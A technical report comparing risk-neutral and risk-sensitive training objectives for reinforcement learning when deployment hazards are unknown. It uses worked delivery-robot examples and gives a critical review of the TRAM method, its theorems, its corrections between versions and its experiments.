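# Training for expected performance or for risk when deployment risks are unknown

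## The choice of objective and the terms needed to discuss it

A training objective is the quantity that a system is trained to maximize or minimize. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, the usual objective is the average total reward. In supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, it is the average error. The developer has to choose the objective before training begins, and often before anyone knows all the conditions in which the system will be used.

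Deployment risks are hazards, constraints or shifts that matter at deployment but that nobody had specified when the developer chose the training objective. *TRAM* (Chehade, Bedi and colleagues) gives examples: a temporary keep-out region for a robot, a revised hazard map for a navigation system, and a new standard of behaviour for an assistant. The developer can ignore such risks during training and use a risk-neutral objective, which counts only the expected reward or loss. Alternatively, the developer can use a risk-sensitive objective, which also weighs how the outcomes are distributed, in the hope that general caution during training will help with the particular hazard later.

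Whether it is wiser to train for expected performance or for risk depends largely on what happens once the hazard exists. Sometimes the developer learns of it in time to retrain, though Chehade and colleagues point out that retraining is expensive and slow, and that the rules sometimes forbid it once a model is in use. In other cases, the developer receives a hazard map but cannot change the parameters. The system can then pick the policy that best suits the map from a source library, which is a set of policies trained beforehand and frozen for reuse. If no map ever arrives, any caution the system shows has to come from training. An argument that works for a robot with a fresh hazard map can therefore fail completely for a robot without one.

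### Three meanings of "risk"

Statisticians use the word for an average. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, defines the risk of a predictor with parameters w as its expected loss,

R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x, w)) dP(x, y),

where L measures the discrepancy between the right answer y and the prediction f(x, w), and P is the distribution that generates the examples. Nobody can compute R(w) directly, because P is unknown, so the learner minimises the average loss over the training set instead. That is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Danger doesn't come into it: a spam filter with low risk is one that makes few mistakes on average. Vapnik's set-up also takes P to be fixed, so a change in the data after training falls outside it. ERM is therefore a risk-neutral objective, which is an awkward sentence but a correct one.

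In finance and control theory, risk means the spread of outcomes or their bad tail. Two robots can collect the same average reward even though one occasionally loses everything. The expected value does not distinguish them because it weighs good and bad outcomes equally, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). Mortensen and Talebi warn in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) that expected return may therefore be inadequate in high-stakes uses such as medical treatment and transport. Risk-sensitive control replaces the mean with another measure of the whole distribution. This measure need not be cautious, and *R2L* (2025) notes that some choices favour rare windfalls.

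A deployment risk is a hazard or rule that arrives after training. A forbidden zone on a map is defined by location, not by the distribution of returns, and Chehade and colleagues give two reasons why the variance of the return can miss it. If the robot and its surroundings both behave deterministically, the variance is zero even on a path through the zone. If there is randomness, a path through the zone may have a steadier reward than a safer detour whose variation is harmless. An objective can therefore be risk-sensitive in the financial sense and still give no protection against a new hazard.

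### Three routes, and what a policy is

An example helps to distinguish these. A delivery robot has to take one of three routes. Route A is a short cut that usually earns a high reward but occasionally goes badly wrong. Route B always earns the same reward. Route C earns a reward that varies modestly.

| Route | Outcomes | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.1 × variance | Average of the worst 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
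| A | 10 with probability 0.9, −20 with probability 0.1 | 7 | 81 | −1.1 | −20 |
| B | always 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 8 or 2 with equal chance | 5 | 9 | 4.1 | 2 |

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and "always take A" is a very simple one. The general setting is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward at every step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected return of a policy π is

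J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

By expected return the robot should take A, with 7 against 6 and 5.

The occupancy of a policy is the share of discounted time that it spends on each state and action:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at time t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying each share by the expected reward for that state and action and adding the results gives (1 − γ)J(π), so the expected return is a linear function of the policy's occupancy. Exposure to a forbidden zone is also linear in occupancy, because it is the sum of the shares that fall inside the zone. But policies with the same occupancy can differ in the spread of their returns. For example, a robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and B for the whole day spends the same share of its time on each route as a robot that tosses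 the coin before every trip, but the first robot's daily totals vary much more.

The convex hull of a set of occupancies is the set of all their weighted averages, w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. A robot with frozen policies for routes A and B can reach any split between them by picking one policy at random before each journey, but no split will put it on C. If a system switches policies in the middle of a journey, its occupancy may fall outside the hull, and Chehade and colleagues have to treat this case separately.

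### Objectives that count spread or the tail

The simplest risk-sensitive objective subtracts a variance penalty from the mean:

E[G] − κ · Var(G),

where G is the return and κ the weight of the penalty. A's outcomes lie 3 above and 27 below its mean, so its variance is 0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 27² = 81, and a weight of 0.1 is enough to drop it to last place. In fact B beats A at any weight above 1/81, because A's lead in the mean is only 1. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) reports that practitioners in manufacturing and process control like this objective for its single parameter with a plain engineering meaning. Its weakness is that it penalises good luck as well as bad. Imagine a fourth route that pays 6 nine times in ten and 30 otherwise. It is never worse than B, yet at a weight of 0.1 it scores about 3.2 against B's 6.

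Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, avoids this by looking only at the bad end: it is the average outcome in the worst stated fraction of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it for continuous losses, as the expected loss once the loss has passed a given quantile. The robot's outcomes come in lumps, and for lumps the definition needs more care. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, supply a version that works for any distribution. With q the lowest value such that Pr(G ≤ q) is at least α,

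CVaR(G) = (1/α) · ( E[G · 1{G ≤ q}] + q · (α − Pr(G ≤ q)) ),

where 1{G ≤ q} is 1 if the outcome is at or below q and 0 otherwise. (Acerbi and Tasche call this quantity the tail mean and give CVaR the opposite sign, as a loss; with returns it is easier to keep low values bad.) For C at α = 0.1, q is 2 and half of all outcomes are at or below it, so the formula gives (1 + 2 × (0.1 − 0.5))/0.1 = 2. The correction term matters. For A at α = 0.2, q is 10, and a naive average of everything at or below 10 would return the ordinary mean of 7. The formula gives −5: half of the worst fifth is −20 and the other half is 10.

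At the 10% level, CVaR ranks B first, as the variance penalty does. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that, for normally distributed losses, minimising CVaR and minimising variance lead to the same portfolio, provided that the probability level is at least one half and the required average return is a binding constraint in both problems. The two criteria can disagree when the distribution is skewed, as it is for the windfall route, whose worst 10% of outcomes are all 6.

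Entropic risk takes yet another approach and scores a return by

−(1/β) · log E[exp(−βG)].

The exponential gives large losses a very large weight. As β approaches 0 the score approaches the mean; a positive β is risk-averse and a negative β risk-seeking, as *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) sets out. At β = 0.01 route A still scores higher, with about 6.6 against B's 6. At β = 0.1 A's score is about −0.7, and the ranking reverses just above β = 0.02. A developer has no obvious way to know in advance whether 0.01 or 0.1 is the right amount of caution. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* makes the related criticism that β has no direct interpretation in terms of the variance of returns.

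All of these belong to one family, the optimised certainty equivalents, which Mortensen and Talebi define as

max over η of ( η + E[u(G − η)] ).

One can think of η as an amount taken for certain and of u as the value placed on what is left over. Setting u(x) = x gives the mean, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) tabulates the choices of u that give the other objectives. The variance penalty needs a small change to fit this form. Its u levels off above a certain gain, so a bigger win can never lower the score, and the windfall route can no longer rank below B. At a weight of 0.1, none of the three original routes reaches that level, so their scores in the table do not change.

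When a system acts over many steps rather than making a single choice, its designer must also decide where to apply the risk measure. Mortensen and Talebi distinguish a static version, which applies it once to the total return, from a recursive version, which applies it at every step to the rewards still to come. The static version controls overall risk but may let the system pass through dangerous states on the way. Its best plan can also be time-inconsistent, meaning that the plan that was best at the start may no longer look best halfway through. The recursive version avoids time-inconsistency but may make the system too cautious. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that entropic risk is the only static measure that keeps the step-by-step equation on which most reinforcement learning algorithms rely.

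### A hazard with no known probability

Everything so far takes the distribution of outcomes as given. Economists have separated known from unknown probabilities since Keynes and Knight in 1921, as Kuhn and colleagues recount, and the term for the second case is ambiguity. Suppose that a hazard costing 12 will lie on exactly one of the robot's routes and nobody knows which. The mean returns become:

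| Hazard lies on | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −5 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 7 | −6 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 6 | −7 |

A developer willing to assign probabilities can still choose the route with the highest average. If each location is equally likely, the routes average 3, 2 and 1, so A remains the best. B has a higher average than A only if the probability that the hazard is on A exceeds the probability that it is on B by more than one-twelfth.

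A developer who distrusts any such probabilities can use the minimax rule: choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Kuhn and colleagues write the general problem as

min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of E[loss(x, Z)], with Z drawn from P.

Here x is the decision, Z stands for the uncertain conditions, and 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions or environments against which the objective protects. Solving this problem is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). For the robot, the ambiguity set contains the three rows of the table. The worst entries are −5 for A, −6 for B and −7 for C, so a robot that must commit to one route should take A, the short cut that the variance penalty and CVaR both rejected. The order changes again if the developer looks at the worst 10% within each row instead of the mean, because A's loss can then reach 32 when the hazard is on it, against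 6 for B and 10 for C. A worst-case objective is therefore incomplete until the developer specifies both the ambiguity set and how to measure performance within it.

The contents of the ambiguity set should be questioned in the same way. A common choice is a neighbourhood around the training distribution with an adjustable radius. Kuhn and colleagues point out that at radius zero the problem reduces to ordinary expected loss. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) shows that for small neighbourhoods the worst-case loss is approximately the expected loss plus a multiple of some measure of its spread. For one widely used class of neighbourhoods, that measure is the standard deviation. A robust objective and a risk-sensitive one can therefore be nearly equivalent. But some neighbourhoods only reweight the outcomes that occurred in training. B's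 outcome in training was always 6, so reweighting cannot produce −6. The set protects against the hazard only if the developer has included something like it.

Regret changes the yardstick. It is the gap between what a policy achieved and the best that was achievable had the deployment conditions been known:

regret(π, h) = max over π′ of J(π′, h) − J(π, h),

where J(π, h) is the expected return of π under hazard h. A robot that knew where the hazard lay would earn 6, 7 and 7 in the three rows. Measured against that, A's regrets are 11, 0 and 0, B's are 0, 13 and 1, and C's are 1, 2 and 14. The largest regret is smallest for A, so here regret agrees with minimax. The two need not agree in general, since a disaster that strikes every route equally can decide a minimax calculation but adds nothing to anybody's regret.

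Chehade and colleagues apply the same idea to a source library. They define risk regret as the lowest deployment risk available within the library's convex hull minus the lowest available to any policy, where both must meet a minimum reward. By this measure, even C is useful. It is not the best policy under any of the objectives above, but if hazards of the same size lay on both A and B, C would still return 5 while the others returned −5 and −6. A library without C would then contain no good policy.

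Chehade and colleagues would train for expected reward on varied tasks, keep the resulting policies, and account for the risk at deployment, when someone can specify it. Defenders of robust and tail objectives would build the worst case or the bad tail into training, so that protection does not depend on anyone identifying the hazard. Those who expect no one to identify it, but find worst-case training too pessimistic, would minimise the largest regret. A developer who expects to learn late how much risk users will tolerate can train one model for a range of tolerances and set the level at deployment.

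## Training for expected reward and adding the risk at deployment

A developer who guesses the wrong risk during training may remove behaviour that the real risk later requires. Chehade and colleagues base their case for risk-neutral training on this danger. They argue that policies trained with a variance penalty can all end up with much the same cautious behaviour, and that no selection rule at deployment can then recover the lost alternatives.

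Suppose the delivery robot's developer trains it on three tasks, each of which adds a bonus of 3 to a different route. If the robot maximizes only expected return, the route with the bonus is best in each task, so it learns A, B and C in turn. With a variance penalty of 0.1, A scores 1.9 even with the bonus, against 6 for B, so the robot learns B twice and C once. Then hazards that lower the return by 12 appear on both B and C. The risk-neutral library still contains A, with a mean return of 7, while the best mean return in the cautious library is −6.

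The variety in this example comes from the tasks. Without the bonuses, the risk-neutral robot would have learned A three times, and a hazard on A would have left it just as stuck. Risk-neutral training therefore helps only if the source tasks already favour different solutions. Chehade and colleagues generalise the argument in a minimax theorem about source libraries, but their deployment method needs only a sufficiently varied library.

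### What return variance misses

Besides this loss of variety, Chehade and colleagues have the two complaints already described, that variance is zero when everything behaves deterministically and that it does not reflect where the robot goes. Variance also misses hazards in individual steps and any drift from an approved standard of behaviour. For example, a robot that loses 5 on every odd step and regains 5 on every even step ends each journey with the same total, so the variance of its return is zero despite the losses along the way.

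Both complaints also apply to the CVaR of the return and to entropic risk, since these depend only on the distribution of totals. But neither complaint is an argument against training for risk in itself, because a developer who knew where the forbidden zone was could avoid both problems by penalising time spent there during training. Chehade and colleagues accept that risk-sensitive training works when the developer knows the future risk.

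### How TRAM chooses an action

Their method is TRAM, short for test-time risk adaptation via mixture of agents. It has four steps.

1. The developer trains policies π₁, …, πₙ for expected reward on different tasks and freezes them.
2. The developer estimates and stores the occupancy dⱼ of each policy. In a small grid this means solving a set of linear equations. In a larger environment it means running the policy many times and counting.
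3. When the new risk becomes known, an operator writes it as a function ρ of occupancy and computes one number, ρ(dⱼ), for each policy.
4. At every state s, the system gives each combination of a policy j and an action a the score

scoreⱼ(s, a) = Qⱼ(s, a) − c · ρ(dⱼ),

and takes the action with the highest score. Here Qⱼ(s, a) is the expected discounted return on the new task from taking a and then following πⱼ, and c is the weight on risk.

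The system repeats the fourth step at the next state, where a different policy may give the best score. No parameters change, so the approach resembles post-hoc calibration, which corrects the outputs of a predictor that has already been trained.

Suppose a new forbidden zone covers part of route A, and the frozen policy for A spends 30% of its time there. If ρ is that share, A scores 7 − 0.3c and B scores 6, so the robot takes A as long as c is below about 3.3. Other choices of ρ include how much rewards vary from step to step, the distance from a reference behaviour, and the barrier penalty −log(τ − share), which grows without limit as the share of time in the zone approaches a tolerance τ. An operator with a fixed tolerance can also exclude every policy whose stored risk exceeds that tolerance.

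To compute Qⱼ quickly, Chehade and colleagues mostly use successor features, the discounted totals of a fixed list of features that a policy can expect to collect. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, multiplying the totals by a new task's weights and adding the results gives the policy's value on that task without further training.

The weight c has no natural scale, because it converts a risk into units of reward. Chehade and colleagues used c = 5 for a robot arm. In a navigation benchmark, however, the action values ran from about 100 to 100,000 and the risk was a probability, so only weights between about 10,000 and 1,000,000 changed the robot's choices. An operator who moves to a new library has to find the useful range again.

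### The bound on lost reward

Chehade and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the system gives up by reusing old policies. The bound assumes that the new task has the same dynamics as the source tasks and that each source policy is optimal for its own task. It also assumes that small changes in occupancy cause only small changes in risk: for some constant L,

|ρ(d) − ρ(d′)| ≤ L · Σ |d(s, a) − d′(s, a)|.

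Write π* for the policy with the highest expected reward on the new task, and gap(π, j) for the expected discounted sum, along the path of π, of the absolute difference between the new reward and the reward of source task j. Then, from any starting state and action,

Q*(s, a) − Q_TRAM(s, a) ≤ min over j of ( gap(π*, j) + gap(πⱼ, j) ) + 2Lc.

The proof first adds the same number to every score so that the least risky policy in the library has a penalty of zero. This does not change which action scores highest, and every other policy then has a penalty bⱼ ≥ 0. Occupancies sum to one, so two of them can differ by at most 2 in total, and no bⱼ exceeds 2Lc. Let F(s, a) be the largest value of Qⱼ(s, a) − bⱼ over the library.

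Next comes the Bellman update, which replaces an estimate of value by the immediate reward plus γ times the estimate at the next state. Apply it to F, with the robot choosing the action that makes F largest. For every j the result is at least Qⱼ − γbⱼ, since the robot could have copied πⱼ, and that is at least Qⱼ − bⱼ because bⱼ is not negative. One update therefore never lowers F. The update also preserves order, so further updates never lower F either, and in the limit they give the true value of the robot's policy. Hence

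Q_TRAM ≥ F ≥ Qⱼ − 2Lc for every j.

The last step is to compare πⱼ with π*. Moving π* from the new task to source task j changes its value by at most gap(π*, j). On the source task, πⱼ does at least as well as π*, and moving πⱼ back to the new task changes its value by at most gap(πⱼ, j). Adding the two gaps gives the bound. Comparing risk-adjusted values, Q minus c times the risk, adds the difference between the two policies' penalties, which is at most another 2Lc, so the total is at most 4Lc.

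The version of May 2026 stated a stronger result. It had only gap(π*, j) in the bracket, and the constants were the other way round, with 2Lc for risk-adjusted value and 4Lc for reward alone. The later revision by Chehade and colleagues includes both gaps, and a small example shows why both are needed. Suppose a robot can either stay out of a district for a reward of 0, or enter it and choose between a side street and the main street. In the source task, the reward was 2 for the side street and 1 for the main street, so the frozen policy enters and takes the side street. In the new task, the reward for the side street is −10 and the reward for the main street is still 1. The best plan is to enter and take the main street. The rewards along that path are the same in both tasks, so gap(π*, j) is zero, and with c = 0 the May bound on the loss is also zero. But the score for entering is calculated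 as if the robot will then follow the frozen policy into the side street, so the robot stays out and earns 1 less than it would under the best plan.

The May proof also omitted the combined policy's risk penalty. It showed that the policy's expected reward is at least F, then treated this as a bound on its risk-adjusted value. The revision restores the penalty.

Even the corrected bound gives little assurance of safety, because the comparator π* maximises reward and ignores the hazard. In the example with the zone on route A, π* drives through the zone, so a small distance from π* is no sign of caution. The 4Lc term does not limit risk either. Any two policies differ in risk by at most 2L, so the last step of the proof would hold even if the robot followed the riskiest policy possible. The guarantee also weakens as the operator puts more weight on safety. In the navigation benchmark, where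 c reached 1,000,000 and the stored risk was a probability, the same argument could allow a loss of up to 1,000,000 in action values that did not exceed about 100,000.

Errors in the scores are another difficulty, because the revision multiplies them by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 at the benchmark's discount factor of 0.99. The revision also corrects the allowance for evaluating policies under slightly wrong dynamics, making it 99 times as large as in the May version at that discount factor. The barrier penalty satisfies the assumption about L only if every policy stays clear of the tolerance τ, because the penalty's slope grows without limit near τ.

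### Stored risk and actual risk

*Test Time Risk Adaption with Mixture of Agents*, a 2025 abstract for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, described TRAM as optimising a weighted combination of predicted return and occupancy risk. Chehade and colleagues now make the weaker claim that it is a surrogate. The risk in the score is that of following a single source policy from start to finish, but the robot may switch between policies at every step.

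A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose two frozen policies both reach the goal from the depot without entering a new forbidden zone. Policy 1 drives north and turns left at the first junction. Policy 2 drives east and never reaches that junction, but from there it would go straight on through the zone, which is the quickest way to the goal. Both stored risks are zero, so TRAM sends the robot north and then straight on into the zone, and raising c makes no difference.

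Chehade and colleagues bound the size of this error when ρ is convex. Let wⱼ be the discounted share of time in which the robot uses policy j, and let ε be the total absolute difference between the robot's actual occupancy and the weighted average of the stored ones. Then

ρ(d_TRAM) ≤ Σ wⱼ ρ(dⱼ) + Lε.

Replacing the actual occupancy with the average changes the risk by at most Lε, and by convexity the risk of the average is no greater than the average of the risks. In the junction example the sum is zero, so all the danger comes from ε. The operator can measure ε only by running the combined policy. But an operator who can do that safely, in a simulator that contains the hazard, can also count how often the robot enters the zone.

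Switching between source policies during an episode can also help. In one set of navigation tests, Chehade and colleagues compared TRAM with a simpler rule that picks one source policy for the whole episode. At one setting, TRAM reached the goal in 72% of episodes and hit the barrier in 22%. The nearest single policy reached the goal in 46% and hit the barrier in 29%. Choosing at random between the four single policies they list could also reach the goal in up to 72% of episodes, but the robot would then hit the barrier in about 59%. TRAM's results were far outside the range that mixing those four policies could achieve, and in this case they were better.

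Another method avoids the mismatch by building risk into the value itself. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, also combine frozen policies action by action, but they evaluate each policy by its entropic risk from the current state onwards. In practice they approximate this by the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which they compute by storing the covariance of the successor features alongside their mean. Entropic risk satisfies its own step-by-step equation, so the monotonicity argument applies directly to the risk-adjusted value. Their theorem guarantees that the combined policy's own entropic score is at least that of the best source policy minus 2ε′ per remaining step, where ε′ is now the error in evaluating the sources.

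If entering the zone in the junction example carried a random penalty, this method would account for it as soon as it evaluated policy 2 from the junction. However, it can account only for risks that appear in the reward. TRAM can handle a much wider range of risks, but its guarantee covers only reward.

Gimelfarb and colleagues prove this guarantee for arbitrary source policies, including risk-neutral ones. A developer could therefore train a library for expected reward and still use their scoring rule at deployment. Risk-averse source training matters for a second theorem, which bounds the distance from the best risk-averse policy on the new task. TRAM has no equivalent result because its comparator is risk-neutral.

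### Experiments with hazards added after training

Chehade and colleagues first tested TRAM on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained four risk-neutral policies to reach different targets, then chose a new target and placed a barrier in the workspace. A trial counted as a failure if the tip of the arm entered the barrier. Across 100 trials, the failure rate was 26% with TRAM, compared with 85% with risk-neutral transfer, and the arm finished only modestly further from its target. The sampling error on each rate is about four percentage points, too small to explain the difference. It is less clear how well the result would carry over to other barriers.

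The larger test used Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which a simulated robot navigates to a goal. The goal was at (0.7, 0.7), and after training the experimenters added a circular barrier of radius 0.18, centred on the line from the origin to the goal. Over 1,000 episodes, TRAM reduced the probability of hitting the barrier from 0.502 to 0.209. The variance-based method of Gimelfarb and colleagues improved only modestly on risk-neutral transfer, as one would expect, because the barrier was a place to avoid and not a source of random reward. With a frozen safety score, the CVaR of exposure to the barrier was close to TRAM's, but the robot hit the barrier more often.

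Neither measure reflects whether the robot reached its goal. A separate experiment in the later revision does, with a goal at (0.5, 0.5), 39 source policies and 300 episodes per evaluation. Chehade and colleagues compared TRAM with constrained PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with an added penalty that adjusts itself to meet a safety target. They trained PPO on the actual goal and barrier for 750,000 steps, with the target that the robot hit the barrier in at most 10% of episodes.

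| Method | Training on the new task | Reached the goal | Hit the barrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained PPO | 750,000 steps | 0.997 | 0.240 |
| TRAM, c = 64,000 | none | 0.630 | 0.360 |
| TRAM, c = 128,000 | none | 0.366 | 0.290 |
| TRAM, c = 1,000,000 | none | 0.102 | 0.086 |

Chehade and colleagues conclude that the two methods occupy different operating points and that neither dominates. This is true only at the largest weight c. At the two smaller weights, PPO did better on both measures. At the largest, TRAM hit the barrier less often than PPO, which missed its own target, but TRAM also failed to reach the goal nine times in ten, and a robot that never moved would presumably have hit the barrier even less often. The PPO figures come from a single training run, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

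PPO saw the hazard during training, and the comparison shows how much that helps. The experimenters estimate that its training took about 40 minutes. Retraining is not an option when rules forbid it or the robot must respond at once. But if 40 minutes and a simulator are available, the case for relying on a frozen library looks weak, at least on this benchmark.

TRAM also has drawbacks at deployment. In these experiments the stored risk was each policy's probability of hitting the barrier, so a new barrier meant running all the policies again. At 0.94 seconds per run and 200 runs per policy, the largest number that Chehade and colleagues timed, 39 policies would take about two hours one after another, or about three minutes in parallel. Stored occupancies could avoid the reruns, but only if they record the information needed to calculate the new risk. In a continuous environment the developer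 has to choose a coarse summary of the robot's states. The timing test used a histogram of progress towards the goal and of cost, which is not in general enough to work out how often the robot would cross a new circle on the floor. The developer may therefore still have to guess at future hazards when choosing what to store.

Raising c did not always make the robot safer. With a barrier of radius 0.30, doubling c from 128,000 to 256,000 increased the probability of a hit from 0.450 to 0.553. Chehade and colleagues attribute such reversals to the limited number of episodes and to switching between policies with similar stored risks. An operator should therefore test a new setting before trusting it to be more cautious.

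The final test used two language models with 7 billion parameters each, Zephyr-Qwen-2-7B and Dolphin-Qwen-2-7B, as source policies, with prompts from the Berkeley Nectar dataset. A separate reward model supplied the new objective. The risk was the KL divergence between a source model's output distribution and that of a reference model regarded as safe, which measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. Choosing for reward alone gave the highest score from the reward model, but GPT-4, acting as judge, rated TRAM's answers higher in most pairwise comparisons.

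This suggests that the KL penalty kept the system from exploiting errors in the reward model. It is weaker evidence about safety, since a general preference for one answer over another does not measure harm. The procedure is also uncertain, because Chehade and colleagues described choosing between complete responses in May, but their revision describes choosing token by token. They acknowledge that they do not fully specify the decoding and judging settings, released no code, and left error bars across independent seeds out of their main figures.

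### Whether risk-neutral training makes better sources

In the main Safety-Gymnasium test, every transfer method used the same frozen library, so the drop from 0.502 to 0.209 is evidence for scoring policies by the actual hazard at deployment. The test did not compare libraries produced by risk-neutral and risk-averse training, because it included no risk-averse library.

Only the gridworld experiments, in which the robot moves between squares on a small map, compare source policies trained in different ways. Chehade and colleagues found that TRAM took high-reward paths when there was no hazard and became cautious when one appeared, while the variance-based method was cautious throughout. They attribute this to the variance-based method's risk-averse training. But the two methods also scored their policies differently, and on these maps a variance score does not detect a forbidden zone, whatever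 policies the library contains. A fairer test would apply TRAM's scoring rule to two libraries, one trained for expected reward and one trained to be risk-averse, and compare the results.

An example from Gimelfarb and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that risk-averse training must make policies too similar. They trained two risk-averse policies on a five-by-five grid with two types of trap, where a random move replaced the robot's intended one 20% of the time. Both types of trap carried a penalty of 20 in one training task and no penalty in the other. Training produced a safe route in the first task and a hazardous one in the second, although both policies had the same aversion to risk. In the new task, only one type of trap carried a penalty. Risk-averse scoring combined the two policies into the best risk-averse route for that task, while risk-neutral scoring did not.

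The library kept its variety because the training tasks differed in their hazards. Any developer who can list the places where a hazard might later appear can vary the training tasks in the same way, even without knowing which places will matter.

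## The minimax theorem for risk-neutral policy libraries

Besides their experiments, Chehade and colleagues offer a minimax theorem as a general argument for risk-neutral training. According to the theorem, when nobody knows the deployment risk in advance, the risk-neutral library has the smallest worst-case regret of all the libraries the developer could have trained with different amounts of caution. The proof is short and correct, but it assumes what a developer would most want proved.

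### The statement and its proof

Suppose that the developer trains on a fixed list of tasks with weight λ on risk, and call the resulting library S_λ. The risk-neutral library is then S₀. Write co(S) for the convex hull of a library S and D for the set of all occupancies that any policy can achieve. At deployment the operator requires an expected reward of at least V. For a deployment risk ρ, the regret of the library is

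regret(S, ρ) = min { ρ(d) : d in co(S), J(d) ≥ V } − min { ρ(d) : d in D, J(d) ≥ V },

where J(d) is the expected reward of occupancy d on the new task. Regret is never negative, because every mixture in the hull also belongs to D.

The theorem has three assumptions. The hull of S₀ contains the hull of S_λ for every λ. Every hull contains at least one occupancy that meets the reward floor V. And the risks are L-Lipschitz, as in the bound on lost reward, with the distance between two occupancies written as

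‖d − d′‖ = Σ |d(s, a) − d′(s, a)|.

The conclusion is

max over ρ of regret(S₀, ρ) = min over λ of ( max over ρ of regret(S_λ, ρ) ).

The proof has four steps.

1. Fix a risk ρ and a weight λ. The risk-neutral library can reach every mixture that S_λ can reach, so its lowest achievable risk is no higher.
2. The other term in the regret is the same for both libraries. Hence regret(S₀, ρ) ≤ regret(S_λ, ρ).
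3. This holds for every ρ, so it also holds for the largest regret over all ρ.
4. No λ therefore achieves a smaller worst-case regret than S₀. Since λ = 0 is itself one of the candidates, the minimum over λ equals the worst-case regret of S₀.

The second step compares the libraries risk by risk, which is stronger than a minimax result. It implies that S₀ also has the lowest average regret, whatever probabilities are assigned to the possible risks. Chehade and colleagues need the Lipschitz condition only to keep the regrets finite. The proof doesn't use the fact that S₀ is risk-neutral. If the hull at λ = 0.1 contained all the others, the same four steps would show that 0.1 was the best weight. The theorem therefore shows that a developer should prefer a larger hull to a smaller one inside it, which is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show which kind of training produces the larger hull.

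### What changed between the versions

In May 2026, Chehade and colleagues wrote in the main text that risk-neutral training preserves the widest hull, as if this were part of the theorem. They listed it as an assumption only in the appendix, in the form that a larger λ restricts the occupancies that training can attain.

The May version also subtracted the two minima in the opposite order, so regret was never positive and was zero for any constant risk. Constant risks are L-Lipschitz, so the largest regret was zero for every library and the theorem reduced to 0 = 0. With that sign, the appendix's inequality between the regrets of S₀ and S_λ had the wrong direction.

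The later revision corrects the sign and moves the hull assumption into the theorem. Chehade and colleagues now say that risk-neutral training does not guarantee this assumption, and that someone has to establish it for the libraries being compared.

A variance penalty leaves every policy available to training but changes which one scores best on the training objective, and a library contains only the best-scoring policy from each task. The May wording suggests why the assumption might look natural, since a hard limit on risk would shrink the set of available policies.

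### A cautious library with the larger hull

Suppose the delivery robot has only routes A and B, and the developer trains it on two tasks. The first task has the same payoffs as the original route example. In the second, both routes have a guaranteed payoff.

| Source task | Route A | Route B | Learned with no penalty | Learned with a variance penalty of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | mean 7, variance 81 | always 6 | A | B |
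| 2 | always 10 | always 6 | A | A |

Risk-neutral training returns A in both tasks because A has the higher mean in each. With the penalty, A scores −1.1 in the first task, which is lower than B, but it still scores higher than B in the second, where nothing varies. The cautious library therefore contains both routes and can mix them in any proportion, while the risk-neutral library contains only A. If a hazard then appears on A, only the cautious developer can switch to B.

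This is the reverse of the earlier example with the bonuses, in which the developer lost route A by being cautious. Both examples are ordinary and use the same penalty of 0.1, and their results differ only because the tasks do.

The example also shows how demanding the hull assumption is. Routes A and B are corners of the occupancy set, meaning that neither is an average of other achievable occupancies. A library's hull contains a corner only if the library itself does. So if cautious training returns a corner policy on any task, the assumption requires risk-neutral training to have returned the same occupancy on some task. For libraries made up of corner policies, the assumption means that cautious training never produces an occupancy that risk-neutral training would not.

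### How far a library is from full coverage

The theorem does not cover cases where neither hull contains the other or where the cautious hull is larger. This report derives a more general comparison below; the formula and proof do not come from Chehade and colleagues.

Let D_V be the set of achievable occupancies that meet the reward floor, and let H be the part of the library's hull that meets it. Assume that H is not empty. Define δ as the largest distance from any point of D_V to the nearest point of H:

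δ(S) = max over d in D_V of ( min over h in H of ‖d − h‖ ).

Then, over all L-Lipschitz risks,

max over ρ of regret(S, ρ) = L · δ(S).

To show that regret is at most Lδ, let ρ be any L-Lipschitz risk and let d* be the occupancy in D_V with the lowest risk. The point h in the library's hull nearest to d* is at most δ away from it, so ρ(h) is at most ρ(d*) + Lδ. The library's best mixture has risk no higher than ρ(h), so its regret is at most Lδ.

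To show that some risk reaches this bound, let d̂ be the point of D_V that is farthest from H and consider the risk

ρ̂(d) = L · ‖d − d̂‖.

By the triangle inequality, ρ̂ is L-Lipschitz. Its lowest value over D_V is zero, at d̂. Every point of H is at least δ away from d̂, so the lowest value the library can achieve, and hence its regret, is exactly Lδ.

In the two-route example, suppose the reward floor is 6 or lower, so both routes qualify. The occupancies of A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 2 apart. The worst-case regret is then 2L for the risk-neutral library and 0 for the cautious one. For the earlier libraries trained with bonuses, if the floor is low enough to admit all three routes, the worst-case regret is 0 for the risk-neutral library and 2L for the cautious one.

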